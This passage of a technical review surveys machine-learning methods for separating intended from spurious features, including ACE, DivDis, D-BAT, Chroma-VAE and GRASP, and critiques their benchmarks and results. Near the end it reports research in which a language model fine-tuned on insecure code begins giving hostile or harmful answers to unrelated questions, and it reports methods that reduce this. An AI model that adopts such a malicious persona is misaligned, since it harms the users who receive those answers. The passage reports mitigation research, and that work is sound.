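The 100 photographs contain equal numbers of each kind of conflict case, but real data may not. Daniels and colleagues used a version of the celebrity faces in which hair colour is the intended feature and gender the spurious one. The labelled set shows only blond women and dark-haired men. In an unlabelled set with a mix rate of 50%, 49% of the photographs show dark-haired women and 1% show blond men.

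Even with a very cautious guess that the mix rate is at least 10%, splitting it evenly between the two patterns would set the minimum for blond men at 5%, and four in five of the targets for that pattern would be false. The pooled version avoids this because its minimum applies only to the total.

Daniels and colleagues compared both versions on six datasets, and the choice mattered considerably. Separate minimums did better on the three balanced datasets, while pooling did better on the three unbalanced ones. For their main results, they used the better version for each dataset. A user would have to judge how balanced the conflict cases are without seeing their labels, though the balance of the labelled set may be a hint.

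Pooling removes the protection against hybrids. With the faces, one head could answer "blond" only for blond women and the other could answer "dark" only for dark-haired men. The two would disagree on every conflict case and have the lowest possible pooled loss. At a mix rate of 50%, the first head would be right about hair colour in 99% of the photographs but wrong about every blond man, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

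Users can also leave out a pattern they know can't occur, as Daniels and colleagues did in a test on detecting tampered measurements. DivDis and D-BAT have no equally direct way to build in such knowledge.

### Raising the minimum gradually

ACE starts training with an assumed minimum of zero and raises it by the same amount after each pass through the data. The heads first fit the labels, then have to disagree on a few photographs where the pattern is clearest, and on more as they improve. This limits how many early mistakes self-training could reinforce.

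Daniels and colleagues also ran ACE without gradually raising the minimum. With a minimum of 50% and a low true mix rate, the results were substantially worse. With a minimum of 10%, the difference was modest. The gradual rise probably helps because the minimum does not exceed the true mix rate early in training, so the heads may learn the right two features before many false targets appear.

Batch size also matters, because ACE selects photographs within each batch, and a batch may contain a smaller share of conflict cases than the whole unlabelled set. Suppose 10% of the unlabelled photographs are cows on sand and the user assumes this rate. In a batch of 64, the size Daniels and colleagues used for images, ACE then selects six photographs for the pattern, but about 37% of batches contain fewer than six cows on sand. If the user assumes 5%, ACE selects three, and only about 4% of batches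 contain fewer than three. It is therefore sensible to set the minimum somewhat below the best estimate of the mix rate.

Large language models make this harder because memory limits the batch size. For these models, Daniels and colleagues got the outputs for the ranking by running the whole batch without computing gradients. They then computed the gradients in smaller portions.

### Clear boundaries and joint training

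Daniels and colleagues claim three advantages for ACE. It favours boundaries in regions with little data, it can train both heads at once without becoming unstable, and its loss is proper whenever the assumed minimum holds.

Training tends to put boundaries in sparse regions because the loss is lower when the heads give confident answers. If both heads give each answer a probability of 0.5 on a selected photograph, the loss is 1.39 instead of 0.02. A boundary that cuts through a group of selected photographs leaves many of them with probabilities near 0.5, so training moves it out of the group. The mutual information in DivDis doesn't have this effect, because it is already at its minimum of zero when both heads give each answer a probability of 0.5 on every unlabelled photograph.

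This helps if the photographs form clusters whose members share an answer, which researchers call the cluster assumption. One of the test datasets has this assumption built in. Lee and colleagues had spread their points evenly over a plane, and Daniels and colleagues replaced these with four tight clusters, one in the middle of each quarter, to resemble two-valued features with a gap between the values. Success on this dataset is weak evidence of success on data without such gaps.

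A small calculation suggests why joint training is easier with ACE than with D-BAT. Suppose both heads are 90% sure that a photograph shows a cow. D-BAT's penalty falls if either head changes its mind, and it pushes both outputs towards "camel" with equal strength, 0.4 each. Neither head has a reason to stay where it is. ACE first assigns a pattern, say cow/camel. Head 2 then gets a push of 0.9 towards "camel" and head 1 a push of 0.1 towards "cow", just as they would from ordinary labels. (These numbers are the slopes of the losses with respect to each head's output before it becomes a probability.)

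Pagliardini and colleagues avoided the problem by training their classifiers one after the other, but the second classifier then depends on how cleanly the first has learned one feature. Daniels and colleagues found some support for this on the ordinary version of Waterbirds. When they trained the first D-BAT classifier on background labels instead of bird labels, the second became much better at recognising birds. ACE doesn't need a finished first classifier, but its targets still depend on small early differences between the heads.

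### When each loss is proper

A disagreement loss is proper if no other pair of classifiers scores better on it than the true concepts do. Daniels and colleagues proved, for two concepts, exactly when this holds for each method:

| Method | The disagreement loss is proper exactly when | With 10 conflict cases of each kind in 100 photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DivDis | the mix rate equals a₁(1 − a₂) + (1 − a₁)a₂ | Not proper, because the formula gives 50% |
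| D-BAT | the mix rate is 100% | Not proper |
| ACE, separate lists | the assumed minimum for each pattern is no higher than its true share | Proper for minimums of up to 10% per pattern |

Here a₁ is the share of unlabelled photographs in which the first feature indicates a cow, and a₂ is the corresponding share for the second feature.

All three proofs use the fact that the loss can't fall below zero and that some pair can reach zero, so a fully confident correct pair minimizes the loss only if it reaches zero too. For DivDis, it does so only if the two features are independent. If they are, the animal indicates a cow and the ground a camel in a fraction a₁(1 − a₂) of the photographs, and the reverse happens in a fraction (1 − a₁)a₂. These fractions add up to the mix rate in the table. For D-BAT, the correct pair would have to disagree on every photograph, while for ACE it has to disagree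 only on the selected ones. If the minimum holds, there are enough true conflict cases to fill each list, and the correct pair ranks them at the top. If it doesn't hold, at least one selected photograph has a false target, which makes the loss positive.

The 50% mix rate often quoted for DivDis applies when at least one of the features is evenly split. Neither feature is evenly split in the celebrity faces, where the condition holds at a mix rate of about 75%, according to Daniels and colleagues' figures.

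In the linear example by Benoit and colleagues, the best second boundary turns gradually as the mix rate changes, so a small departure from the ideal rate should do little harm. When they varied the mix rate for pictures of digits above vehicles, larger departures from each method's best rate lowered accuracy by up to 30 points.

These proofs don't use the labels, so they compare the correct pair with every other pair, including pairs that misclassify cows on grass. The full training loss penalizes those errors, so DivDis and D-BAT can still work at mix rates where they fail the test.

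A method can also pass the test and fail in practice, as standard training does. ACE with an assumed minimum of zero selects no photographs and is identical to standard training. Lowering the minimum makes it easier for ACE to pass, but the loss then does less to separate the two features. To guarantee the right answer, a loss would have to be strictly proper, meaning only the true concepts reach the minimum. The fence classifier shows that ACE's loss is not strictly proper. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and it is necessary only for an ideal search over all classifiers. Daniels and colleagues simply expect proper losses to work better in practice.

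### Tuning without labels for the conflict cases

Each method has settings to choose, such as λ, the step size and when to stop training. Researchers usually choose them by measuring accuracy on labelled examples that resemble the test data. Under complete correlation, such examples would include labelled conflict cases, which are unavailable by assumption.

Daniels and colleagues instead choose the settings that minimize the total validation loss, which is the sum of the label loss on held-out labelled examples and the disagreement loss on held-out unlabelled ones. The disagreement loss always has a weight of 1 in this sum, even though its training weight λ ranged from 1 to 8 for ACE.

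They argue that this suits ACE because its top-k loss is an ordinary classification loss on probable conflict cases, in the same units as the label loss. In the example, with both heads 99% confident and a minimum of 20%, the total is about 0.06 for the correct pair and about 9.25 for two ground classifiers. The same sum makes less sense for D-BAT. Its penalty pushes the classifiers to disagree on every photograph, so a low value can mean that they have started to mislabel ordinary ones.

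The evidence comes from five datasets with complete correlation, each run from three random starts. For ACE, total validation loss was almost perfectly correlated with test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, the correlation was good when the mix rate matched the method's assumption and weaker otherwise.

I trust this result mainly for data like theirs. The unlabelled pictures in these benchmarks differ from the labelled ones mostly in how they combine the two features, so little else, such as a date or a fence, could cause the disagreement. In the cow example, the fence and animal classifiers have the same total validation loss, and held-out photographs that also contained fences wouldn't distinguish them. Daniels and colleagues also tuned λ on unlabelled sets with the datasets' default mix rates, typically close to 50%, after early trials suggested that the best settings varied little with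 the mix rate. They needed no labels for this, but someone whose only unlabelled data had a mix rate of 10% couldn't tune λ at those default rates.

#### The dispute over labelled accuracy

Lee and colleagues had proposed a simpler rule for DivDis, tuning it by accuracy on held-out labelled data. Daniels and colleagues dispute this rule. They expected it to fail under complete correlation, and their measurements support them. Loss on held-out labelled data was unrelated to DivDis's test performance, and for ACE, models with lower labelled loss tended to perform worse on the test. The two findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues had tested their rule on labelled sets that contained exceptions to the correlation, but the rule fails under complete correlation, which DivDis was partly designed to handle.

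For D-BAT, by contrast, the labelled loss did predict test performance. This makes sense because D-BAT's main risk is too much disagreement, and a classifier that starts mistaking cows on grass for camels also does worse on labelled photographs. Daniels and colleagues therefore used the labelled loss to choose which stage of D-BAT's training to keep.

### Inferring the mix rate

Someone who didn't know the mix rate might be able to estimate it by training ACE at each assumed minimum and keeping the highest one before the loss jumps. In the first table in this section, the top-k loss for the correct pair is 0.04 at assumed minimums of 10% and 20%, then jumps to 3.10 at 30%. These losses are comparable because ACE averages the loss over the selected photographs, however many there are.

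Daniels and colleagues tried this on four image datasets. They varied the total minimum and the minimum for the rarer pattern, then smoothed the validation losses into a continuous surface. The losses gave a very strong signal of the mix rate on the two artificial datasets, which combine digits with clothing or vehicles, and a moderate signal on the bird and face datasets.

With real data the jump is less sharp, so the procedure needs a rule for how much increase to tolerate. Daniels and colleagues kept the highest minimum whose validation loss fell within the lowest 20th percentile, though elsewhere they describe a different rule, which sets the threshold at 20% of the range of losses. They chose the threshold by looking at the true mix rates and test performance on the same four datasets. Choosing it therefore required labels, even though the jump is measured on unlabelled data, and nobody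 has yet shown that the same threshold works on a new dataset.

The estimate can also be too high if the heads disagree on photographs where the features don't conflict. Suppose head 2 disagrees with the ground classifier on all 20 conflict cases and also on the 16 ordinary photographs that show a fence. The heads then disagree on 36 photographs, 18 for each pattern, and the loss is still 0.04 at a minimum of 30%. The loss would jump only at 40%, twice the true mix rate.

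Daniels and colleagues list sensitivity to the assumed minimum as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations, and note that their search takes many training runs. They suggest that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs might identify the conflict cases directly. Such a detector would have to ignore photographs that are unfamiliar for other reasons but on which both features still agree, such as a cow on grass in an unusual style.

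### Funding, patent and code

Besides Aligned AI, the US National Institute on Aging paid for part of the work. Aligned AI has a pending US patent application, probably for ACE, which it filed in April 2023 with a priority date in April 2022, according to Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models*. In a first, non-final decision, the patent office had objected that the invention was obvious, and the company could respond.

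The published abstract of *Systems and Methods for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a classifier with several heads and a loss with two terms, one for predicting the labels correctly and one for disagreeing with the other heads. That description would also fit DivDis, which Lee and colleagues made public two months before the priority date. A patent's claims determine what it protects, and they can be much narrower than its abstract.

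The paper on ACE has appeared in only one version and provides no code for the method. The only code planned for release, once a journal or conference accepts the paper, is for training the measurement predictors used in the tampering test. No other team seems to have published a replication, so all the evidence for ACE still comes from its developers.

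## Separating features inside the network or with generated inputs

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE need unlabelled photographs in which the features conflict, and for many tasks these aren't available. But the labelled photographs show the cows as well as the grass, so a network could in principle learn both features from them. Several methods try to get it to learn both by changing how it uses the labelled inputs. Others generate inputs in which the features conflict, or remove the spurious feature from inside the network.

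### Classifiers with different sensitivities

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a collection of classifiers on the labelled set alone and push them to be sensitive to different parts of the input. They measure sensitivity by the input gradient, a list of how much a classifier's output would change if each number in the input rose slightly. In a classifier that uses only the ground, the entries for the animal's pixels are close to zero. For two classifiers g₁ and g₂ and an input h, the penalty is

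δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h),

which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. Training minimises the label losses of all the classifiers plus λ times the sum of δ over every pair of classifiers and every labelled input.

The label losses determine the classifiers' answers on the labelled photographs, and the gradients determine how those answers change as the input moves away from those photographs. Classifiers with different gradients should therefore give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, such as a cow on sand.

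In the two-weight model, the gradient is the pair of weights. Two copies of the largest-margin classifier, with weights 0.3 and 0.1, have δ = 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10, while a ground-only classifier and an animal-only classifier have δ = 0. But two classifiers with weights (0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) also have δ = 0, and both give every labelled photograph a margin of 1 and label a cow on sand "camel". Unaligned gradients therefore don't guarantee that either classifier uses the intended feature.

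For their main test, Teney and colleagues built the four-part collages that Lee and colleagues later used for DivDis. They trained small networks directly on the pixels and reported the best classifier for each part, with accuracy in percent:

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 classifiers, no penalty | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 classifiers with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
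| 32 classifiers with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 classifiers with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Trained on that part alone | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Without the penalty, all 32 classifiers used the digit. With it, each of the other parts was learned by some classifiers, and larger collections mostly did better on the harder parts. The method does not guarantee that a collection will contain a good classifier. Teney and colleagues note that a classifier may mix several features if there are too few classifiers, and that a single useful feature may be split among several classifiers if there are too many.

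The collages suit this penalty because each feature occupies its own region of the picture. Two features of the same region, such as a digit's shape and colour, depend on the same pixels. In Lee and colleagues' test, the penalty also failed to help on Waterbirds, although a bird and its background mostly occupy different pixels.

A second test used Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), a set of photographs of six activities. Each activity has a typical setting in the training photographs, such as rock for climbing, and a different one in the test photographs, such as ice. Teney and colleagues trained their classifiers on the output of a fixed ResNet-50 network. The best of 64 classifiers scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. Penalising the size of each gradient, without comparing classifiers, gave 67.0%, so the small gain on BAR may have little to do with diversity.

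### Orthogonal directions in pretrained features

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, build the separation into the model instead of adding a penalty. A fixed pretrained network first turns each photograph into a list of numbers, typically about a thousand. The method then has two steps:

1. Project. Find the direction in this list that best predicts the labels in the labelled set, then the best direction at right angles to it, and continue until there are d directions.
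2. Probe. Fit a linear classifier to the d resulting numbers, using a few labelled examples from the new situation.

In the two-weight model, the first direction is (3, 1), which mixes the ground and the animal. The only direction at right angles to it is (−1, 3), which gives 0 for every labelled photograph and so doesn't predict the labels. But it gives 6 for a cow on sand and −6 for a camel on grass. Adding three times the second direction to the first gives (0, 10), which uses only the animal. The original labels provide no reason to combine the directions this way, so choosing this combination requires more information, such as a labelled photograph of a cow on sand.

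Last-layer retraining could find the same classifier, but it fits all of the thousand or so weights at once. Chen and colleagues prove that the extra error of a classifier restricted to d directions has two parts. One depends on how much of the best classifier lies outside those directions, and it shrinks as d grows. The other grows roughly with √(d/M), where M is the number of new labels. A few well-chosen directions therefore help most when labels are scarce.

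The experiments support this. On Living17, an image benchmark with many classes, the method reached 91.2% accuracy with one new label per class, compared with 87.1% for last-layer retraining. With five labels per class, the accuracies were 99.2% and 98.8%. The method also beat the gradient penalty on average on three of four datasets. One direction was often enough if the old correlation still held in the new data, but more were needed if it had reversed.

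Project and Probe needs no unlabelled set, but it needs labelled conflict cases to train its classifier, whereas DivDis needs them only to choose between finished heads. Chen and colleagues also used a labelled validation set from the new situation to choose d and other settings, so they used more labels in total than the few used for fitting.

### Erasing the easy feature

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, assume that a network computes easy features in its early layers, and that these features then keep later layers from learning harder ones. Their method removes the easy features by alternating between two steps:

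1. Train the main network on the labels as usual. Also train a small side network to predict the labels from what an intermediate layer already computes, without letting its errors change the main network.
2. At regular intervals, freeze the side network and change the layers below it so that it can no longer predict the labels.

The second step uses a forgetting loss, which is lowest when the side network gives every label the same probability. With two labels, the loss is −½ log q(cow) − ½ log q(camel), where q is the side network's output. This loss is 2.31 when the side network is 99% confident in one label and falls to 0.69 when it gives each label a probability of one half. The position and size of the side network determine which features count as easy.

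The method produces a single classifier that ideally no longer uses the easy feature. Tiwari and Shenoy recognise that this is a problem if the easy feature was the intended one, so they choose the settings by validation accuracy. In their controlled tests, they kept one feature predictive in the validation pictures and randomised the other, which amounts to using labelled conflict cases to decide which feature the classifier keeps using.

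On coloured digits, the sieve raised accuracy from 57.0% with standard training to 99.5% when the colour was random. On digits above vehicles, it raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 62.4%, and the 62.4% figure varied by nearly 5 points between runs. Accuracy fell to 48.9% when only the digit was informative, so the sieve had removed the digit feature. Removing this shortcut was evidently not enough to make the network learn much about vehicles.

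On BAR, the sieve scored 72.1% when Tiwari and Shenoy tuned it on some of the test pictures, and 65.8% when they tuned it on held-out training pictures, which contain no conflict cases. They compare the 65.8% with 35.3% for standard training. However, the sieve started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and ordinary classifiers on pretrained features averaged 62.0% in Teney and colleagues' test, so the sieve itself probably contributed much less than the 30-point difference.

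### Confining the shortcut to part of a code

*Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) also tries to remove the shortcut, but first sets aside part of the network's internal code to hold it. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from that code. The code is divided into two parts, z₁ and z₂. A classifier takes only z₁ as input, while the reconstruction uses both parts. Training minimises the reconstruction and classification losses together.

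If z₁ is small, the easiest way to predict the labels is to store the shortcut there. The other part, z₂, then has to hold most of the remaining information used for reconstruction, including the intended feature. Yang and colleagues discard the first classifier and train a new one on z₂. To check the split, they keep one part of a picture's code, replace the other with random numbers, and look at the reconstructions. With coloured digits, keeping z₁ preserved the colour but not the digit, and keeping z₂ did the reverse. If z₁ is too large, it stores both features and leaves little in z₂ that predicts the labels.

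The first three rows below use complete correlation. In the last row, the collection that an X-ray came from matched the diagnosis 90% of the time. Accuracies are in percent.

| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Standard, average | Standard, worst group | Chroma-VAE, average | Chroma-VAE, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blond hair | Gender | 64.2 | 29.4 | 82.0 | 54.4 |
| Attractive | Smiling | 62.5 | 21.5 | 66.9 | 53.1 |
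| Clothing | Digit | 50.4 | 0.6 | 78.5 | 73.8 |
| Pneumonia | Source of the X-ray | 85.0 | 10.3 | 59.9 | 57.8 |

The method did best on images with digits above clothing, where the shortcut needs only one bit of information. On the X-rays, average accuracy fell by 25 points, and worst-group accuracy was not far above guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in average accuracy to the VAE, which doesn't model the X-rays well enough to keep all useful detail. They also expect difficulty with shortcuts that contain a lot of information, such as the land and water backgrounds in Waterbirds. The grass behind a cow could cause the same problem.

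Reconstructing the picture was not enough to prevent shortcut learning. In a test where colour usually indicated the wrong label, an ordinary VAE classifier scored 13.2%, a standard classifier 17.8%, and the classifier on z₂ 72.4%.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) finds that classifiers built on newer generative models cope better with realistic changes in the data than standard classifiers do. A generative classifier models the pictures for each label and picks the label under which a new picture is most probable. Complete correlation is harder to handle, because neither the "cow" model nor the "camel" model was trained on a cow on sand. The sand makes such a picture improbable under the "cow" model, and the cow makes it improbable under the "camel" model, so the larger feature could still determine the answer.

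### Generating the missing combinations

A generator could supply the conflict cases that a disagreement method needs. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023), Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, on three datasets whose features were completely correlated. The models sometimes produced combinations absent from their training pictures, such as a heart in a colour that no training heart had.

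Whether the model generates useful new combinations of features depends on when training stops. Early on, it often generates new combinations but draws them badly. Later, the pictures look right and some still combine features in new ways. After that, the model reproduces its training data more exactly and new combinations become rare. A perfect model of the labelled cow photographs would never draw a cow on sand, so the method relies on the generator making this kind of error.

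Scimeca and colleagues then trained ensembles of 100 classifiers to fit the labels and disagree on 3,000 generated pictures. They tried five disagreement losses, including one adapted from DivDis. Without a disagreement loss, every classifier relied mainly on the shortcut. The next table gives the largest share that switched to another feature under any of the five losses:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Generated pictures | Real pictures with uncorrelated features |
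| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured shapes | Colour | 11% | 16% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Ethnicity | 23% | 38% |
| Celebrity faces | Pale skin | 9% | 14% |

On every dataset, more classifiers switched away from the shortcut with real pictures than with generated ones, although Scimeca and colleagues call the two sources comparable. Most classifiers kept the shortcut either way. A classifier counted as having switched if its accuracy was highest on the test for another feature, even if that accuracy was low. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 92.0% to 81.6% for the ensemble in which 23% switched.

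The experiment didn't fully avoid real conflict cases either, because Scimeca and colleagues used pictures with uncorrelated features to choose the strength of each disagreement loss. But they suggest choosing the generator's stopping point without such pictures, by looking for high disagreement between classifiers with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

A large pretrained image generator could draw a cow on sand, but someone would first have to recognise the ground as a possible shortcut and mention it in the prompt. The generator can also have the same correlations as the data. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided edits tend to reproduce biases from the generator's training, so even a small edit can change something else. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of edits that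 change hair colour and gender together, turning a blond woman into a dark-haired man. The edited image still fits the usual correlation, so it doesn't help separate the two features.

### Removing a concept from a language model

If someone can recognise the spurious feature inside a network, they can remove it without needing any conflict cases. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) tried this on the task of identifying a person's profession from a short biography. In the labelled set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman.

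Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a long list of features that people can often interpret. The researchers found the features that most affected the classifier's answers, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. This removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender, and worked as well as choosing 55 features using labelled biographies in which gender and profession were independent. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the features differently, but people still pick the gender features by hand.

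Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe it as deleting labelled concept directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. If h is the list of activations and v is a concept direction of length 1, the model continues with h − (h · v)v, so the fine-tuned model can't use anything represented along v.

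Compared with disagreement methods, CAFT needs access to the model's internals, a model that represents the concept separably, and someone to identify the unwanted concept. But it doesn't need inputs on which the features conflict. It also produces one model without the concept, whereas disagreement methods keep both candidates.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to avoid needing concept labels. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single direction of change in each adapted weight matrix. It then restarts from the original model and removes that direction from every update. If g is the update and D is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new update is g − (g · D)D. The method doesn't remove what the pretrained model already represented along D.

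They tested GRASP on a known side effect of training a model to write insecure code. The model can start giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The intended feature is the coding task, and the spurious one is the malicious persona that all the examples share.

| Method | Labels for the concept | Misaligned answers | Insecure code, as trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 4.0% | 93.9% |
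| CAFT with principal components | Yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoders | Yes | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | None | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After a model was fine-tuned on financial advice from mostly right-leaning posts, the chance of a right-leaning political answer rose from 33.6% to 47.3%. GRASP reduced it to 39.7%.

These results depend on strong assumptions. GRASP treats the largest direction of change as spurious, which is reasonable if every example shares one persona while the task involves many separate skills. In the two-weight model, every update points along (3, 1), so removing that direction leaves no update, and the model learns neither the ground nor the animal. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where their assumptions plausibly hold, and suggest inspecting the direction before removing it.

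### Features the network never captured

A method can't recover information that is missing from the network or generator it relies on. Project and Probe works on the output of a fixed network, as did Teney and colleagues' classifiers on BAR. If that network outputs the same numbers for a cow on sand and a camel on sand, no classifier trained on those numbers can tell them apart, however many labels it gets. Likewise, if a generator renders every animal as the same brown blur, a second classifier can't learn the difference between cows and camels from its images.

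Further training can change a network's features, but it may not build the missing one. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) studied this with small language models that learned about 5,175 cities from statements such as the distance between two of them. The models then learned to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training example used cities only in the Americas or only elsewhere, and the test examples combined cities from both groups.

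Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across 278 models that differed only in their random start and the order of their data, although all had similar losses after pretraining. In another experiment, Yang and Park used pretraining statements that never linked the two groups of cities. Fine-tuning on exactly those missing relations left accuracy on the angle task at 11%, which they count as no generalisation. Accuracy rose well above chance when they instead trained such a model to match the internal representations of one trained on both groups together, but training it to match that model's outputs had almost no effect.

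These are small models of an artificial world, and the experiment has no spurious feature, so the figures don't apply to photographs. The limit probably matters little for cows, because large image networks have usually been trained on pictures of cows against many backgrounds. It probably matters more for specialised images such as X-rays.

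## How the methods compare in tests

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE suit different mix rates, so a fair comparison has to vary the mix rate. Aligned AI designed a benchmark for this about three years before the ACE paper. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, online by July 2022, introduced a set of pictures called HappyFaces.

### HappyFaces

Each picture shows a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. The benchmark has three datasets:

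- In the labelled set, smiling faces always say "HAPPY" and the others always say "SAD".
- The unlabelled set contains all four combinations, and its mix rate varies.
- The validation set has equal numbers of the four combinations, so half its pictures are conflict cases.

The company also held back a test set of similar composition. A method has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. Neither feature counts as the intended one, because the labels fit an emotion detector and a text reader equally well.

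The first measure of success is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test pictures right. The second is average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method scores 1. Methods that need few conflict cases do better on both measures. The long-term aim is a method that needs only a single picture.

The baseline score is about 75%. If both heads use the word, the one scored on the word gets 100% and the one scored on the expression gets 50%, which averages 75%. Two hybrids, such as "happy if either feature indicates it" and "happy only if both do", also average 75%.

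A pair of heads that classifies the ordinary pictures correctly scores at least 75% on average, as long as the scorer matches heads to features in the better of the two possible ways. On a conflict case, the word and the expression point to opposite answers, so any answer is right about exactly one of them. Swapping the matching therefore turns every wrong answer into a right one, and vice versa, so the better matching gives at least 50% on the conflict cases. With 100% on the ordinary half, the average is at least 75%.

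Aligned AI claimed that its own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 across mix rates from 0 to 30%. The method, then unpublished and called "extrapolate", was probably a forerunner of ACE. Its average is about 61% of the way from the floor of 0.75 to a perfect score of 1.

The two scores are consistent. If performance starts at 0.75 with no conflict cases and rises in a straight line to 0.925 at 10%, it would have to average about 0.936 between 10% and 30% to fit both scores. But if 0.925 is an average over the two classifiers, it could come from 100% on the word and 85% on the expression, which would miss the benchmark's requirement of 90% on both.

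These scores deserve some caution. The company designed the benchmark, chose the range of mix rates and scored its own method, including a variant tuned for low mix rates. The published method it compared against, DivDis, works best at mix rates near 50%, well outside the scored range.

The text is also easy to crop out of the pictures by hand. When a reader asked how to stop people from doing this and training on each part separately, the answer was to ask them not to cheat. Another reader objected that a buyer of a safety system would want its makers to build in that kind of knowledge. The reply was that HappyFaces is a toy model of a different problem, automatically detecting features that unexpectedly stop occurring together after engineers have deployed a system.

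EffiSciences, a French organisation, later used a similar benchmark in a public competition, *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity*, which ran from January to mid-March 2023. The images were old and young faces with the word "old" or "young" written on them, and the word always matched the face in the labelled set. There seem to be no later published scores on HappyFaces itself, and the paper on ACE tests the method on other data.

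### Six datasets with complete correlation

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets.

| Dataset | Intended feature | Spurious feature | What the labelled set contains | The conflict cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points in a plane | One coordinate | The other coordinate | Two opposite clusters | Evenly split |
| Digits and clothing | Garment | Digit | Zeros with tops, ones with bottoms | Evenly split |
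| Digits and vehicles | Vehicle | Digit | Zeros with cars, ones with trucks | Evenly split |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | Land birds on land, water birds on water | 80% land birds on water, 20% water birds on land |
| Celebrity faces | Hair colour | Gender | Blond women, dark-haired men | 98% dark-haired women, 2% blond men |
| Sentence pairs | Contradiction or not | Negation word | Contradictions with a negation word, other pairs without | 94% contradictions without one, 6% other pairs with one |

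The first three datasets are artificial, and so are the scenes in Waterbirds. The faces and sentences are real, but researchers created the complete correlation. The datasets therefore test whether a method can separate two known features, but they don't show how often complete correlation occurs in practice or whether unlabelled data would then contain the right conflict cases.

The splits in the last column stayed the same as the mix rate changed. At a mix rate of 10%, only one celebrity photograph in 500 shows a blond man, so a batch of 64 has about a one in eight chance of including any. A method can then do well on average while learning almost nothing about blond men.

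### The results across mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with three random starts for each, which makes 90 runs per method across the six datasets. They ran ACE with assumed minimums of 10% and 50%. The score is the accuracy averaged over both features, minus what standard training achieves.

| Method | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
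| ACE, minimum 10% | Best of all at a mix rate of 10% | Accuracy fell as the mix rate rose |
| ACE, minimum 50% | Best of all at 50% and above | Poor below 50% |
| DivDis | Its own best result was at 50% | Worse the further the rate was from 50% |
| D-BAT | Its own best result was at 100% | Low median at every rate |

ACE came first at mix rates of 50% and 100%, the rates that suit DivDis and D-BAT best. But no single setting of ACE did well at every mix rate. A minimum of 50% produces false targets when the mix rate is low, and a minimum of 10% leaves most conflict cases unconstrained when it is high. Neither setting suits a mix rate of 25%, which is well above the 10% minimum but below the 50% minimum.

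In worst-group accuracy on birds, hair colour and contradictions, ACE with a minimum of 50% roughly matched or beat every other method across the mix rates, even where its assumption was false. Its poor average at low mix rates must therefore come partly from other measures or from the artificial datasets. DivDis learned the intended feature better than the spurious one on the birds and faces, although standard training prefers the spurious one and DivDis has no reason to favour either. Someone who only wants a bird classifier would therefore lose less by using DivDis than the combined score suggests.

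The researchers used test labels to decide which head to score on which feature. This probably inflates the scores only slightly, because there are only two ways to match two heads with two features. If both heads guessed at random on 1,000 conflict cases, picking the better matching would raise their accuracy on those cases by less than one point on average. More importantly, someone using the method in practice would not already have such labels and would need to get them.

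For tuning, by contrast, the researchers used no labels from the unlabelled set, which makes their comparison stricter than the original tests of D-BAT. However, they chose separate or pooled minimums for ACE according to each dataset's balance. They also developed ACE and ran all the competing methods themselves.

#### Why D-BAT did badly

The points in a plane show what happens when D-BAT's first classifier mixes the two features. Suppose the labelled clusters are centred on (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the conflict cases on (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Neither coordinate is easier to learn. The straight line that separates the labelled clusters with the largest margin is the diagonal halfway between them, which runs through the centres of both conflict clusters.

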